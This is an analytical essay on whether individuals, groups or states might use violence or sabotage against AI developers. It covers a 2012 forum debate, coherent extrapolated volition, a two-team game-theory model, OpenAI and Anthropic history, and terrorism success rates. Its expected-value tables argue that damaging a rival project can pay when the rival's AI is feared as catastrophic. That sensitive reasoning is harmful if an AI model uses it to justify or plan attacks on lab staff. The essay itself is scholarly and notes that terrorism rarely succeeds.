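# Would states or groups attack AI development, and why AI rather than any other rival?

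## The question and where it comes from

Advanced artificial intelligence might give whoever controls it a large and lasting advantage over everyone else. Some writers on AI safety and governance have therefore asked whether people or governments would use force to stop its development. They consider acts ranging from one person's assault on a company's staff to a military strike by a nuclear-armed state. They draw on research into terrorism, the history of attacks on rivals' weapons programmes, and an older debate about whose values a very powerful AI should serve.

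In an online discussion from 2012, a debate about whose values an AI should serve turned into a debate about violence. One commenter wanted an AI that would act only on what all of humanity would agree to. Another preferred an AI that served a smaller, like-minded group, and expected such a project to raise more money because donors would share its values. The first commenter threatened to oppose such a team, discourage its funders and bomb its headquarters, since an AI for one group could leave everyone else's values unfulfilled for ever. The second replied that nobody can know in advance what an AI for all humanity would decide, so bombing its builders could also make sense if that improved one's own chance of finishing first.

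The same commenter then turned from private groups to governments. The small research institute whose ideas the two were debating would never be in a position to bomb anyone, the commenter said, but states would go to war to stop one another from building such an AI if they took the prospect seriously. An army with plans of its own would not hesitate long to destroy an unprotected civilian laboratory. The commenter concluded that any builder should work in absolute secrecy and launch as early as possible. The first commenter found this ridiculous and instead proposed a pact under which every team would commit to an AI for everybody and use force only against teams that refused. The exchange was hypothetical, so it is evidence of how the argument runs, not of what anyone intended to do.

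A year earlier, the essay *Self-improving AGI* had made a similar forecast based on public opinion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can handle the whole range of tasks that people can. The writer, who came from psychology, thought the public would stay apathetic as long as such systems looked like science fiction, and expected serious violence once progress in robotics and other fields made them credible. The writer also expected other powers to respond if an American laboratory, or someone working in a garage, was producing one. As a remedy, the essay proposed a half-secret international project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

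Readers of the essay pointed out that under secrecy, fewer people check the code for mistakes and separate teams cannot warn one another about dangerous designs. One reader added that people who oppose open projects should ask whether they would rather live in a world with only secret ones. The writer admitted that the preference for secrecy was a gut feeling, and the forecast of violence had no firmer basis.

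### Takeoff, alignment and the singleton

These forecasts depend on a takeoff, a period in which AI improves so fast that whoever controls it, or the AI itself, could gain decisive power. The process is like a workshop that makes its own machine tools. If each set of tools lets the workshop make a better set in less time, a competitor who opens a month later falls further behind every week. The usual end point of a takeoff is superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

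The motive to attack depends heavily on how fast a takeoff would be. In the discussion under *Self-improving AGI*, one reader guessed that if an AI could improve itself explosively, even a small head start would bring an easy victory. Someone replied by suggesting that access to human-built infrastructure might still matter if the process took days or weeks rather than minutes or seconds. The first reader answered that he had meant days or weeks all along, though he called the timing very uncertain. Elsewhere in the discussion, a participant thought there was only a small chance that the first such AI would improve explosively at all. An opponent who shares that doubt has much less reason to panic about who is ahead.

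An aligned AI is one that pursues the goals it is supposed to have. A taxi driver who takes a passenger to the hospital she meant, even though she read out the wrong street number, has served her well, but not her companion, who wanted to go to the airport. Similarly, successfully aligning an AI does not settle whose goals it has. It may even make the quarrel over those goals worse, because people who expect the AI to work fear whoever chose its goals rather than an accident.

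A singleton is a single agent or AI with enough power to prevent any rival from arising, much as a landlord who owned every building and empty plot in a town, and never sold, could keep out other landlords. The second commenter of 2012 thought that any powerful AI would have to become a singleton, because an AI that tolerated rivals would have to defend itself forever and would eventually lose. This is a conjecture, but it explains why disagreements that people normally live with could look intolerable in this setting, since the loser of a race to build a singleton could not try again in a few years, as the loser of an election can.

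### A proposal meant to remove the reason to fight

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) was an early attempt to say whose goals such an AI should serve. It was published by the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The proposal, known as CEV, starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

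CEV applies the same idea to humankind. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. As a precaution, Yudkowsky also wanted opposition to break agreement more easily than support creates it, and the AI to need more consensus to steer towards one particular future than to rule one out. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

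Yudkowsky wrote that one purpose of the design was to "avoid creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic". The initial dynamic is the procedure that the programmers first give the AI for working out what people want. His argument uses a thought experiment in which people advise the programmer. Suppose a man called Dennis thinks he ought to own the world. Other people have no reason to want the programmer to listen to Dennis, and they cannot ask for the world themselves, because the programmer removes each adviser's own name from the advice, leaving only general policy.

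Yudkowsky then tried the test on a hard case, a team of highly competent al-Qaeda programmers who are afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, since he would never do it. They need advice that he would also want them to take. In Yudkowsky's account, they would advise him to consult a wiser version of himself, and to include the whole world, because he would refuse to include only Islam. They could accept this procedure themselves because they expect a wiser humanity to adopt their faith, just as the American expects it to prove him right.

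It is less clear how far this removes the motive to fight. Yudkowsky made the claim only about projects whose builders do not want to rule the world and are cautious enough to suspect themselves of error. He wrote that he did not know whether even those projects would have anything to fight over, though he thought they could agree not to care for as long as they did not know. He was also answering a question about terrorists writing an AI, not attacking one, and he thought careless academic and corporate researchers were far more likely to build one first.

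CEV can calm only those opponents who believe the procedure works and trust the builders to run it honestly. The defender of the narrower AI in 2012 argued that programmers cannot promise an opponent anything about the result, because they don't know what humanity's extrapolated wishes are. If they did, they would write them in directly. The details of the procedure can also create new opponents. When the advocate of the inclusive AI suggested leaving out people whose beliefs no evidence could change, the reply was that anyone who feared exclusion would have one more reason to stop the project.

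The post *why politics are important to less wrong* makes the same point using ordinary politics. People cannot agree even on which values should shape the rules of a political system, and the post takes this as a strong hint that designing a benevolent AI may be impossible. A defender of CEV can answer that today's disagreements come partly from ignorance and would shrink under extrapolation. Perhaps they would, but an attacker acts on the beliefs he holds today.

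### Rival builders and abolitionists

CEV addresses the objections of rival builders much more than those of abolitionists. A rival builder opposes an AI project because he wants a different AI, with other goals, to come first. An abolitionist wants nobody to build such an AI at all.

Rival builders and abolitionists respond differently to almost any offer a developer might make. A share in the design may satisfy a rival builder because it gets some of his values into the result, but it asks an abolitionist to join the project he wants to prevent. Under CEV, the abolitionist's extrapolated wish might count as a strong "no", but only after someone had built the AI. The two also value delay differently. Setting the leading project back a year helps a rival builder if his own team can use the time. It helps an abolitionist only if it leads to something longer, such as a ban, or if he values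 the extra year for its own sake.

Some people fall between rival builders and abolitionists, because they want one team to build AI eventually but act like abolitionists towards every other team. *Sarah Connor and Existential Risk*, a forum post, argued that an AI without concern for people is probably easier to build than a friendly one, so a careless team will probably finish before a careful one. Anyone who accepts this and wants the careful team to win has a reason to slow the careless one down. The post originally included a further suggestion, which the writer removed. After a stronger reaction than expected, the writer explained that it was never a practical proposal.

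### Who might attack, and for what

Individuals, organised groups and states differ in their means and purposes. Terrorism here means violence by a non-state group against civilians to force a political change. A lone attacker may have the same purpose but far fewer means, or may have a private grievance and no plan. Sabotage is deliberate damage to a project's equipment, data or work, meant to delay or disable it, and anyone from a disgruntled employee to an intelligence service might commit it. In a preventive attack, the attacker strikes now because he expects the target to be stronger later. States have usually had the means for such attacks, and an AI takeoff would give them an unusually clear reason.

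States can also use force in a way that private attackers cannot. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* bases this distinction on predictability, because when a state's monopoly on violence works, force comes from a short list of known sources whose rules people can learn and obey to avoid it. A government uses force predictably when it outlaws a kind of AI research and arrests those who continue, but not when it secretly wrecks a foreign laboratory, unless the laboratory knew what to expect from a treaty or a public warning.

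Attackers of any of these kinds may want one of four things:

| Aim | What the attacker wants | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | A company or government gives up the project out of fear | The target changes its policy |
| Delay | The project takes longer | The time lost is worth more than the attack cost |
| Destroy | The project ends for good | Nobody rebuilds it, there or elsewhere |
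| Replace | Another AI comes first | The attacker's favoured project wins the race |

Evidence about one aim does not easily carry over to the others. Coercion works only if the victim decides to give in, and an attack can make people more stubborn. An attack can delay a project whatever the victim decides, so a campaign could fail completely as terrorism and still set a project back several months. During a fast takeoff, that delay might be enough for the attacker.

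### The sceptical argument

Many people find the whole prospect far-fetched. Their case, put as strongly as it allows, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who consider attacking AI development will do so only if they expect the attack to serve their aims better than the alternatives.
2. Terrorism and sabotage rarely achieve their aims.
3. An opponent with money and talent would do better to fund a rival effort, one that aligns an AI with the opponent's own values.
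4. AI developers are one of many communities whose values other people reject, and nothing singles them out as a target.
5. Therefore AI developers should not expect serious, organised attacks, or at any rate no more of them than other unpopular communities face.

Some people who write about AI risk agree that terrorism fails. *Terrorism is bad actually* calls it "empirically ineffective" and argues that this is because people punish it to protect the principle of settling conflicts with words. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* likewise describes terrorist groups as self-sabotaging and generally ineffective, but it argues that terrorists join for company and status more than to pursue political goals. If that is right, terrorism's poor record will not deter them, so a sceptic who relies on this explanation cannot infer from terrorism's failures that they will not try it.

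The advice to fund a rival makes sense only for a rival builder who still has time to catch up. An abolitionist has no AI to fund, and could at most spend the money on lobbying for a ban. If a small head start decides the outcome, the money may arrive too late to help even a rival builder.

How AI development compares with other unpopular communities depends on the takeoff. A project that could produce a singleton threatens to settle the future for everyone else, at least in the eyes of those who believe in one, which a widely detested religious sect or political movement does not usually do. The sceptic can reply that very few people believe in a singleton, and that a danger only a small circle takes seriously will not start wars. That was a strong reply in 2011 and 2012, and even the commenter who predicted war between states expected it only if they came to see AI as a threat.

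The sceptical argument applies least well to states with nuclear weapons. The terrorist groups that failed were weak actors trying to frighten strong ones, but a nuclear-armed government is not weak. Some strategists now expect such governments to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. This idea is known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such a government may well be funding a rival AI already, and it could also sabotage a competitor's project.

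## When an opponent attacks, competes or joins

People who reject the goals of an AI project can attack it, compete with it or try to get a share in it. The advice to fund a rival is based on the assumption that competing works better than attacking. In the online discussion of 2012, the commenter who wanted an AI for all humanity had threatened to bomb the other side, but also tried to calculate when two hostile teams would do better to merge.

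### The two-team model

Each team in the model either cooperates, committing to build an AI for everybody, or refuses and builds one for itself alone. If both cooperate, they pool their resources and face no opposition. A team's chance of finishing first is F(R, R′), which increases with the team's own resources, R, and decreases with its opponent's, R′.

A team puts a value on each possible result: U_self if its own AI comes first, U_everybody if the first AI serves everyone, and U_other if the first AI serves only the opponent. Each team likes its own AI best and the opponent's least, so U_self > U_everybody > U_other. If nobody finishes, the value is zero. A team calculates the value of a choice by multiplying the value of each result by its probability and adding the products.

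The commenter used only letters, but numbers make the model easier to follow. Suppose a team values its own AI at 10, an AI for everybody at 8 and the opponent's AI at 2. Two equal teams have a 0.8 chance of success if they merge. The last two columns show the first team's expected value without a merger, first if each team has a 0.4 chance of success and then if fighting cuts that chance to 0.2.

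| First team | Second team | Expected value for the first team | 0.4 each | 0.2 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Cooperates | U_self × F(R1, R2) + U_everybody × F(R2, R1) | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| Cooperates | Cooperates | U_everybody × F(R1 + R2, 0) | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Refuses | Refuses | U_self × F(R1, R2) + U_other × F(R2, R1) | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| Cooperates | Refuses | U_everybody × F(R1, R2) + U_other × F(R2, R1) | 4.0 | 2.0 |

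With a chance of 0.4 each, the teams face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. A team that refuses gets 7.2 instead of 6.4 if the other cooperates, and 4.8 instead of 4.0 if the other refuses. Both therefore refuse and get 4.8 each, although they could have had 6.4 each by merging.

The teams damage each other so much that each has only a 0.2 chance of finishing first, and six times out of ten neither finishes. Refusing a willing partner now brings a payoff of only 3.6, so neither team has a reason to cheat a partner that will keep its word.

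In general, whether a team gains by merging depends on two ratios. A is the team's chance without a merger divided by the merged team's chance, and B is the same ratio for its opponent. Merging is better for the team than mutual refusal if U_everybody is greater than A × U_self + B × U_other. The team no longer gains by refusing a willing partner once U_everybody reaches A × U_self / (1 − B). In the 0.4 case these thresholds are 6 and 10, and the value of an AI for everybody, 8, lies between them. In the 0.2 case they are 3 and about 3.3, both well below 8.

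Above the higher threshold, cooperating is the better choice only if the other team cooperates too, so the commenter went too far in calling it "the obviously correct decision". In the 0.2 case, a team whose opponent refuses gets 2.4 by refusing as well and only 2.0 by cooperating. Two teams that expect each other to refuse can therefore stay stuck in a fight that both would rather end. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs some assurance about the other before it can safely cooperate.

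In this example, a team should cooperate if it thinks the probability p that the other team will cooperate is higher than one in eight. Cooperating is worth 2.0 + 4.4p, and refusing is worth 2.4 + 1.2p.

### Hidden projects and first strikes

The defender of the narrower AI thought the real situation would be completely different, with many teams that could form several competing alliances. Some players would be strong enough to work alone, or to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Nobody would be able to see how far the others had got, and old political and religious hostilities would decide who worked with whom.

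The defender also pointed out that people usually cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because they expect to play again, and anyone who cheats can expect to be punished in the next round. Once a singleton forms, there is no next round. But the single round would take years, long enough for a dishonest team to join the pact, learn its research secrets and sell them to another alliance.

The model's author answered some of this by suggesting that many teams could play a series of two-team games, in which nearly equal teams merge and the merged team meets the next one. The author also suggested that governments could make all their military affairs public, so that nobody could hide a project. The defender doubted that a series of small games would end the same way as one large game, and thought that full openness would require a large part of the workforce to watch everyone else. The author also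 argued that intelligent builders would notice that they reason alike and would all choose to cooperate. The defender replied that this fails because each builder wants the AI to obey him, so they want different things even if they think alike.

The defender's most serious objection is that a strong player could launch a surprise attack and bomb the alliance while it was still forming. The two-team model leaves this out, because it gives a team that trusts a hostile opponent the same chance of success as one that fights back. Suppose instead that, in the costly conflict, a surprise attack leaves the trusting team with a 0.05 chance of success and the attacker with 0.35. Trusting a hostile opponent is then worth 1.1 instead of 2.0, and betraying a trusting partner is worth 3.9 instead of 3.6. Cooperation is still the best result for both teams, but each now needs to think there is at least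 about a one-in-three chance that the other will keep its word, instead of one in eight.

### What each side thinks the other's AI would do

The two commenters disagreed even more about how good an AI for everybody would be. Its advocate assumed it would be nearly as good as one's own. The defender of the narrower AI expected people's wishes to overlap so little that an AI for everybody would do almost nothing. This commenter also saw no good way to decide how much agreement it should require, since a small minority who believe death is good for people could stop everyone else from escaping it if the requirement were too high, and 99% of people could agree to kill the remaining 1% if it were too low.

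The model is sensitive to this disagreement. If an AI for everybody is worth 5 instead of 8, merging is worth only 4.0 to a team, so it prefers the peaceful race, which is worth 4.8. The model's author at first thought that only the order of the values mattered, but has admitted that this was wrong.

Another participant thought that an AI built for a small, decent group would look after outsiders too, because the group's members care about other people. In the model, this raises U_other. If the opponent's AI is worth 7 to a team instead of 2, the peaceful race gives that team 6.8, more than merging would. The team then has little reason to ask for a share in the design and even less reason to attack. So a developer can weaken the motive for violence by convincing opponents that its AI would treat them well, even if they get no say in its goals. This may be difficult, because opponents have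 to take the developer's word about a system that nobody has built yet.

### Building one's own or damaging the other's

In the model, a team that refuses may be racing peacefully or bombing its opponent. These are very different ways to spend money, and the sceptical argument depends on the difference.

In the peaceful race, each team has a 0.4 chance of winning. Suppose one team gets extra money. It can spend the money on its own project, which improves its chance a little and makes the rival slightly less likely to win. Or it can damage the rival's project, which sets the rival back and gives the team more time to finish first. The rival may then retaliate and undo that gain. The chances in the table are invented and assume that the attack works.

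| Use of the money | Own chance | Rival's chance | Value if the rival's AI is worth 2 | Value if the rival's AI is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4.80 | 0.0 |
| Own project | 0.45 | 0.38 | 5.26 | 0.7 |
| Damage, no retaliation | 0.48 | 0.25 | 5.30 | 2.3 |
| Damage, then retaliation | 0.40 | 0.25 | 4.50 | 1.5 |

If a team merely prefers its own AI to the rival's, it gains almost the same from spending the money on an attack as on building. Once it expects retaliation, building is clearly better. A private attacker would also risk prison and probably lose donors and staff, so the table understates what an attacker would lose.

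If the team believes that the rival's AI would be a catastrophe, worth −10, damaging the rival becomes the better choice, even after retaliation. This is a serious weakness in the advice to fund a rival to the leading project. That advice suits an opponent who finds the project's values disappointing much better than one who expects the project to cause a catastrophe.

The sceptic can still reply that an attack might fail. If an attack works only one time in four and otherwise changes nothing, its value to the frightened team falls from 2.3 to a little under 0.6, even without retaliation, which is less than the 0.7 the team would get from its own project. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often real attacks succeed, and for private groups the best guide is the record of terrorism. Governments have better odds and can also bargain, which theories of preventive war take into account.

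### Why an abolitionist would not fund a rival

An abolitionist might value every such AI at −10, whoever builds it, and the absence of one at zero. In the peaceful race, somebody finishes with probability 0.8, so he expects −8. If he gives money to one of the teams, he raises that probability to 0.83 and expects −8.3, which is worse by his own standards even if he funds the more careful team. The money could help him only if he thought the careful team's AI was much less bad, and then he would be a reluctant rival builder rather than an abolitionist.

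A merger does not help him either, because the merged team also has a 0.8 chance of success. But if the teams fight and each is left with a 0.2 chance, the abolitionist expects only −4. The damage that should lead two builders to make peace therefore benefits him.

Attacking one team helps the opponent less than it would seem, because the other team then has more time to finish. With the numbers in the table, the probability that some team finishes is still 0.73, so his expected payoff is −7.3. A campaign with a one-in-ten chance of winning a lasting worldwide ban would reduce the probability to 0.72, because the ban would apply to every team. Campaigning is therefore slightly better for him than attacking, and it wouldn't send him to prison.

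Some critics of the AI company Anthropic reason similarly. They think that if nobody knows how to control the most powerful systems, it does not matter which laboratory builds them first. In their view, a laboratory that wanted things to go well would refuse to take part and work for rules that bind everyone. A rival builder might agree to such rules for a while, but would lose much more from a permanent ban than an abolitionist would.

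### Sharing the goals

An opponent who can neither win nor stop the race may still be able to bargain for a share in the result. In *Should Effective Altruism be at war with North Korea?*, Hoffman suggests that a stronger AI might give a weaker one "part of its utility function", and the weaker one would concede instead of fighting. A utility function scores every outcome by how much an agent wants it, so the stronger AI would start to pursue some of the weaker one's goals as well as its own.

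This may solve a problem that an equal merger cannot. Suppose that one team has a chance of 0.65 without a merger and the other only 0.1, while a merged team would have 0.8 as before. The stronger team expects 6.7 from working alone and 6.4 from an AI for everybody, so it refuses to merge. The weaker team would accept, because it expects only 2.3 on its own. But they could agree on an AI that favours the stronger team, worth 9 to that team and 5 to the other. Merging would then give the stronger team 7.2 and the weaker one 4.0, which is more than either expects without a deal.

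Both teams would still be tempted to cheat. The stronger team can get 7.4, and the weaker one 4.25, by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. They would need some way to enforce the agreement, such as inspectors both sides trust.

The weaker team also gets a better deal if it can do more damage. If it could cut the stronger team's chance from 0.65 to 0.4, the stronger team would expect only 4.2 from a fight and would accept an equal AI worth 6.4. A participant in a related online discussion similarly argued that two rational agents with different values would agree on an AI that serves a mixture of their values, but only if each can prevent the other from building an AI alone.

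Groups would therefore gain from being able to threaten a project. Daniel Kokotajlo objected to this kind of incentive in a comment on Hoffman's post, which was about nuclear weapons. He argued that large American concessions to the North Korean regime would set a bad precedent because there are many other dictators in the world, and that any concessions should be too small to tempt anyone else into building a bomb. Hoffman replied that Kokotajlo misunderstood the conflict by thinking about incentives this way, since governments that feel encircled may sincerely believe they are defending themselves. He wanted a serious effort to understand their side before anyone decides whether to make concessions.

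Kokotajlo's objection applies to AI developers too. If a company gives anyone who can threaten it a share in its AI's goals, more people will try to become a threat. The company could avoid this by offering everyone a share in advance, whether or not they can do harm, roughly as coherent extrapolated volition would. But the stronger team would then lose the larger share, which was why it had agreed to the deal.

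### A rival to Google

Wealthy people who feared where AI was going have usually competed. The best-documented case is OpenAI, many of whose founders' emails became public through a lawsuit. The first message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is from Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, to the entrepreneur Elon Musk in May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He concluded that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first and proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, after the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

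Altman was thinking as a rival builder. He briefly considered whether AI could be stopped, decided it could not, and went straight on to who should build it first. The following month he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals.

For Musk, the quarrel seems to have been partly about values. According to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), he testified at the 2026 trial that he had asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. Musk said that Page replied this would be fine as long as AI survived, and that he himself called the idea insane. This is Musk's memory of a private conversation, given in a lawsuit he had brought against OpenAI, but it helps to explain why he did not treat Google as an ordinary competitor.

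Musk's emails from the time also support this. In February 2016, he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier, he had guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating what he called a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He thus feared that something very like a singleton could arrive soon. His response in these messages was to recruit better researchers and pay them more.

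DeepMind also seems to have used money against OpenAI. On the day of OpenAI's launch in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it". OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000 and asked them to promise personally to ignore such offers. The claim that DeepMind meant to kill the project is Altman's interpretation of what he had heard. But unlike violence, hiring away a competitor's staff is a legal way to damage its project, and it also strengthens the hirer's own team.

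The founders also hoped to avoid a single winner. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told a journalist's fact checker in 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. If that is true, losing the race is much less terrible. In 2012, however, the defender of the narrower AI had argued that an AI which tolerates rivals will eventually lose to one of them. Nobody has been able to test either claim.

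### The founders fall out

OpenAI's founders wanted to stop any one person or company from controlling AI, but within two years they were arguing over who would control OpenAI. In September 2017, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly as others joined the board. A week later, Brockman and the scientist Ilya Sutskever told him that the planned structure could give him absolute control over an AGI. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that he had feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Within minutes, Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to it.

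One participant in the 2012 discussion had expected this, arguing that alliances ordinarily hold because everyone wants to keep a good reputation, but break when the prize is large enough. Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had neglected the question of control because planning for success had seemed too presumptuous. An agreement to share an AI may therefore be easiest to make when little is at stake.

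*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) gives a timeline of what followed. OpenAI published it while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, so the choice of events serves its case. Musk, who had helped start OpenAI as a rival to Google because he distrusted Google, resigned as co-chair in February 2018. After falling out with OpenAI, he founded a competitor, xAI, in March 2023.

Musk also sued OpenAI. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Altman's deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the jury deliberated for only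 two hours and did not rule on the merits of the complaint.

Musk thus spent money both on his own project and on legal action against someone else's. A lawsuit can delay a competitor or force it to change its plans, and the person who sues usually risks nothing worse than losing. Because rich opponents can sue, violence looks even less attractive to them. Lawsuits work only where both sides obey the same courts, so they are of little use to a government that fears another government's AI.

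The case also shows a risk of funding a rival. The donor cannot be sure that the people he supports will still share his values when they succeed, and by then they may not need his money. In a message among the trial exhibits in The Tech Emails Files, an online archive, Musk worries about funding something that turns out to go in "the wrong direction", which he says is what happened.

### Anthropic and the question of trust

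Anthropic began in a similar way. Dario Amodei, who had led OpenAI's work on the language model GPT-3, left with colleagues and founded the company in 2021. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, writes that he left partly because he thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety. Amodei puts more weight on trust. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer* reports that he told an interviewer he had lost faith in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders and had no technical disagreement with them. In Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026), he describes the solution as "you go off and do your thing", while they do theirs.

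This is close to the assurance game. The two groups might have achieved more together, but one did not trust the other and left. Unlike the teams in the model's costly conflict, they could separate without destroying each other's chances, because Amodei could find investors and staff and the market was large enough for both companies to grow.

These founders, however, had unusual means. Musk had a fortune, and Amodei had the experience and colleagues to build a leading laboratory. Their behaviour is good evidence about people with such means, but we can learn very little from it about opponents with neither money nor technical skill, who could never have founded a rival. The founders also acted when a newcomer could still catch up, or at least believe it could.

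Catching up was expensive even then. In January 2018, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had spent around $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power. That is more than six times what Musk put into OpenAI over its first years. Karpathy did not think OpenAI could raise enough money to compete seriously with Google, and he suggested attaching it to Musk's car company, Tesla. Musk agreed, but thought the chance of balancing Google was small even with Tesla. OpenAI's later success shows that they were too pessimistic, though it had to change its structure to raise the money.

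### Governments that build or copy

Governments can also compete, and they have more money than any private founder. OpenAI's emails show that in July 2017 Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to match American AI research facilities by 2020 and lead the world by 2030. He expected the Chinese to do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course and sent back a three-stage plan. OpenAI would remain a non-profit research organisation until the end of 2017, then become a company that also worked on hardware. The last stage was a government project, with question marks instead of a date.

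Musk was worried about theft rather than bombing. A government that hopes to copy a laboratory's work has a reason not to destroy the laboratory, at least until it has what it needs, can no longer copy fast enough, or thinks it is about to lose the race. An abolitionist has no use for the research and so lacks that reason. China's plan and Brockman's last stage suggest that governments and companies both thought first of building more AI, though neither document shows what a government would do if it fell hopelessly behind.

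### Each new rival speeds up the race

Funding a rival may prevent one attack and still make everyone less safe. OpenAI faced a version of this objection in January 2016, within a month of its launch, when an unnamed correspondent sent Musk an essay and warned him that publishing AI research openly, as OpenAI intended, might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever summarized the essay as arguing that if a takeoff is fast and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, open research makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was useful for recruiting in the meantime.

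Two years later, Karpathy raised the related problem that a weak rival that publishes its research may help the leader "for free", because the leader can copy every advance and apply it at a much larger scale. An opponent who funds such a rival would be paying for the progress of the project he fears. Secrecy prevents this but brings back the dangers that readers of *Self-improving AGI* had pointed out, such as having fewer people check for mistakes.

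Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges the risk of speeding up AI development. The company argues that some dangers appear only in the most capable systems, so safety researchers need to study those systems. But it warns that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy systems they cannot trust, and that safety research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it publicly. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and other public systems had narrowed.

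Anthropic wrote that if safety turned out to be practically unsolvable, nobody should build very advanced AI, and the company would raise the alarm. A rival builder may therefore promise to oppose development if the evidence warrants it, and opponents have to judge how likely a company whose income depends on building is to keep that promise. In February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Amodei admitted to struggling to balance safety with commercial pressure. Critics go further and accuse Anthropic of leading early investors and staff to expect that it would not push the frontier, and then pushing it.

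In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach divides the case for a careful competitor into two parts. The first is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful laboratories build it, so they should stay at the front. The second is that competition over safety will lead other laboratories to raise their standards, in a "race to the top". Dubach thinks the first part has held up better. Altman had already decided in 2015 that nobody could stop AI. This belief is partly self-fulfilling, because every founder who acts on it adds another project that a ban would have to stop.

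The two-team model includes the chance of success but not the time it takes, so it leaves out the possibility that a new competitor may speed up the race. Even if everyone's chances stay the same, the winner might finish three years earlier and have less time to test the system. For an opponent who mainly fears a careless AI, that could cancel the benefit of having a better team in the race.

More competitors also mean more pairs that might fight. Alexander Appel pointed out in a comment on Hoffman's post that *n* nuclear-armed countries form (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, any of which can end up in a dangerous stand-off. Four AI projects make six pairs, and a fifth raises the number to ten. Most of these pairs will never fight, just as OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers without attacking each other. But someone who funds a new project to avoid one conflict gives every existing project another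 rival to watch, and if a takeoff ever looks close, each of them will have to decide again whether it can accept losing.

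## How often terrorism achieves its aims

Most estimates put the success rate of private groups that attack civilians at or below one in ten, although researchers disagree about what counts as success and which groups to include. That is lower than the one-in-four rate at which, in the two-team model, even a frightened team did better to spend its money on its own project.

### Twenty-eight groups and 42 demands

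In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006) studied the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. He took the groups' stated aims at face value, which gave 42 objectives, and compared them with what governments did. He rated each result as a total, partial or limited success, or as no success. He counted total and partial successes as successes, no success as failure, and limited success as neither.

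By this standard, the groups achieved three of their 42 objectives, or 7%. Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, achieved two of them by driving multinational peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and Israeli troops out in 2000. The Tamil Tigers achieved the third by taking control of parts of northern and eastern Sri Lanka from 1990. That was only a partial success, and the Sri Lankan army destroyed the group in 2009. Counting limited successes as well raises the rate to 17%.

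Several of Abrahms's choices made terrorism look more successful. He credited terrorism with every success, even where a peace process or something else might have caused it. He also didn't count it against a group when it provoked reprisals that hurt its own cause. For comparison, he cites research that found a 34% success rate for economic sanctions, which experts widely regard as only minimally effective.

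Some writers give a figure of 0% instead. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, by the essayist Gwern, quotes a later statement by Abrahms that these groups achieved their goals 0% of the time by attacking civilians. Gwern then calls this "a bit low" and offers 7% as a correction from a larger sample. In fact, both figures come from the same 28 groups. Abrahms distinguished groups that mostly attacked civilians from groups that mostly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats, and all the successes belonged to groups that mostly attacked soldiers, police and diplomats. Adding up the entries in his list of objectives gives these totals:

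| Group's main targets | Objectives | Achieved | Limited success | No success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and diplomatic | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Civilian | 28 | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| All | 42 | 3 | 4 | 35 |

The staff and offices of an AI company are civilian, so the 0% figure is the more relevant one here.

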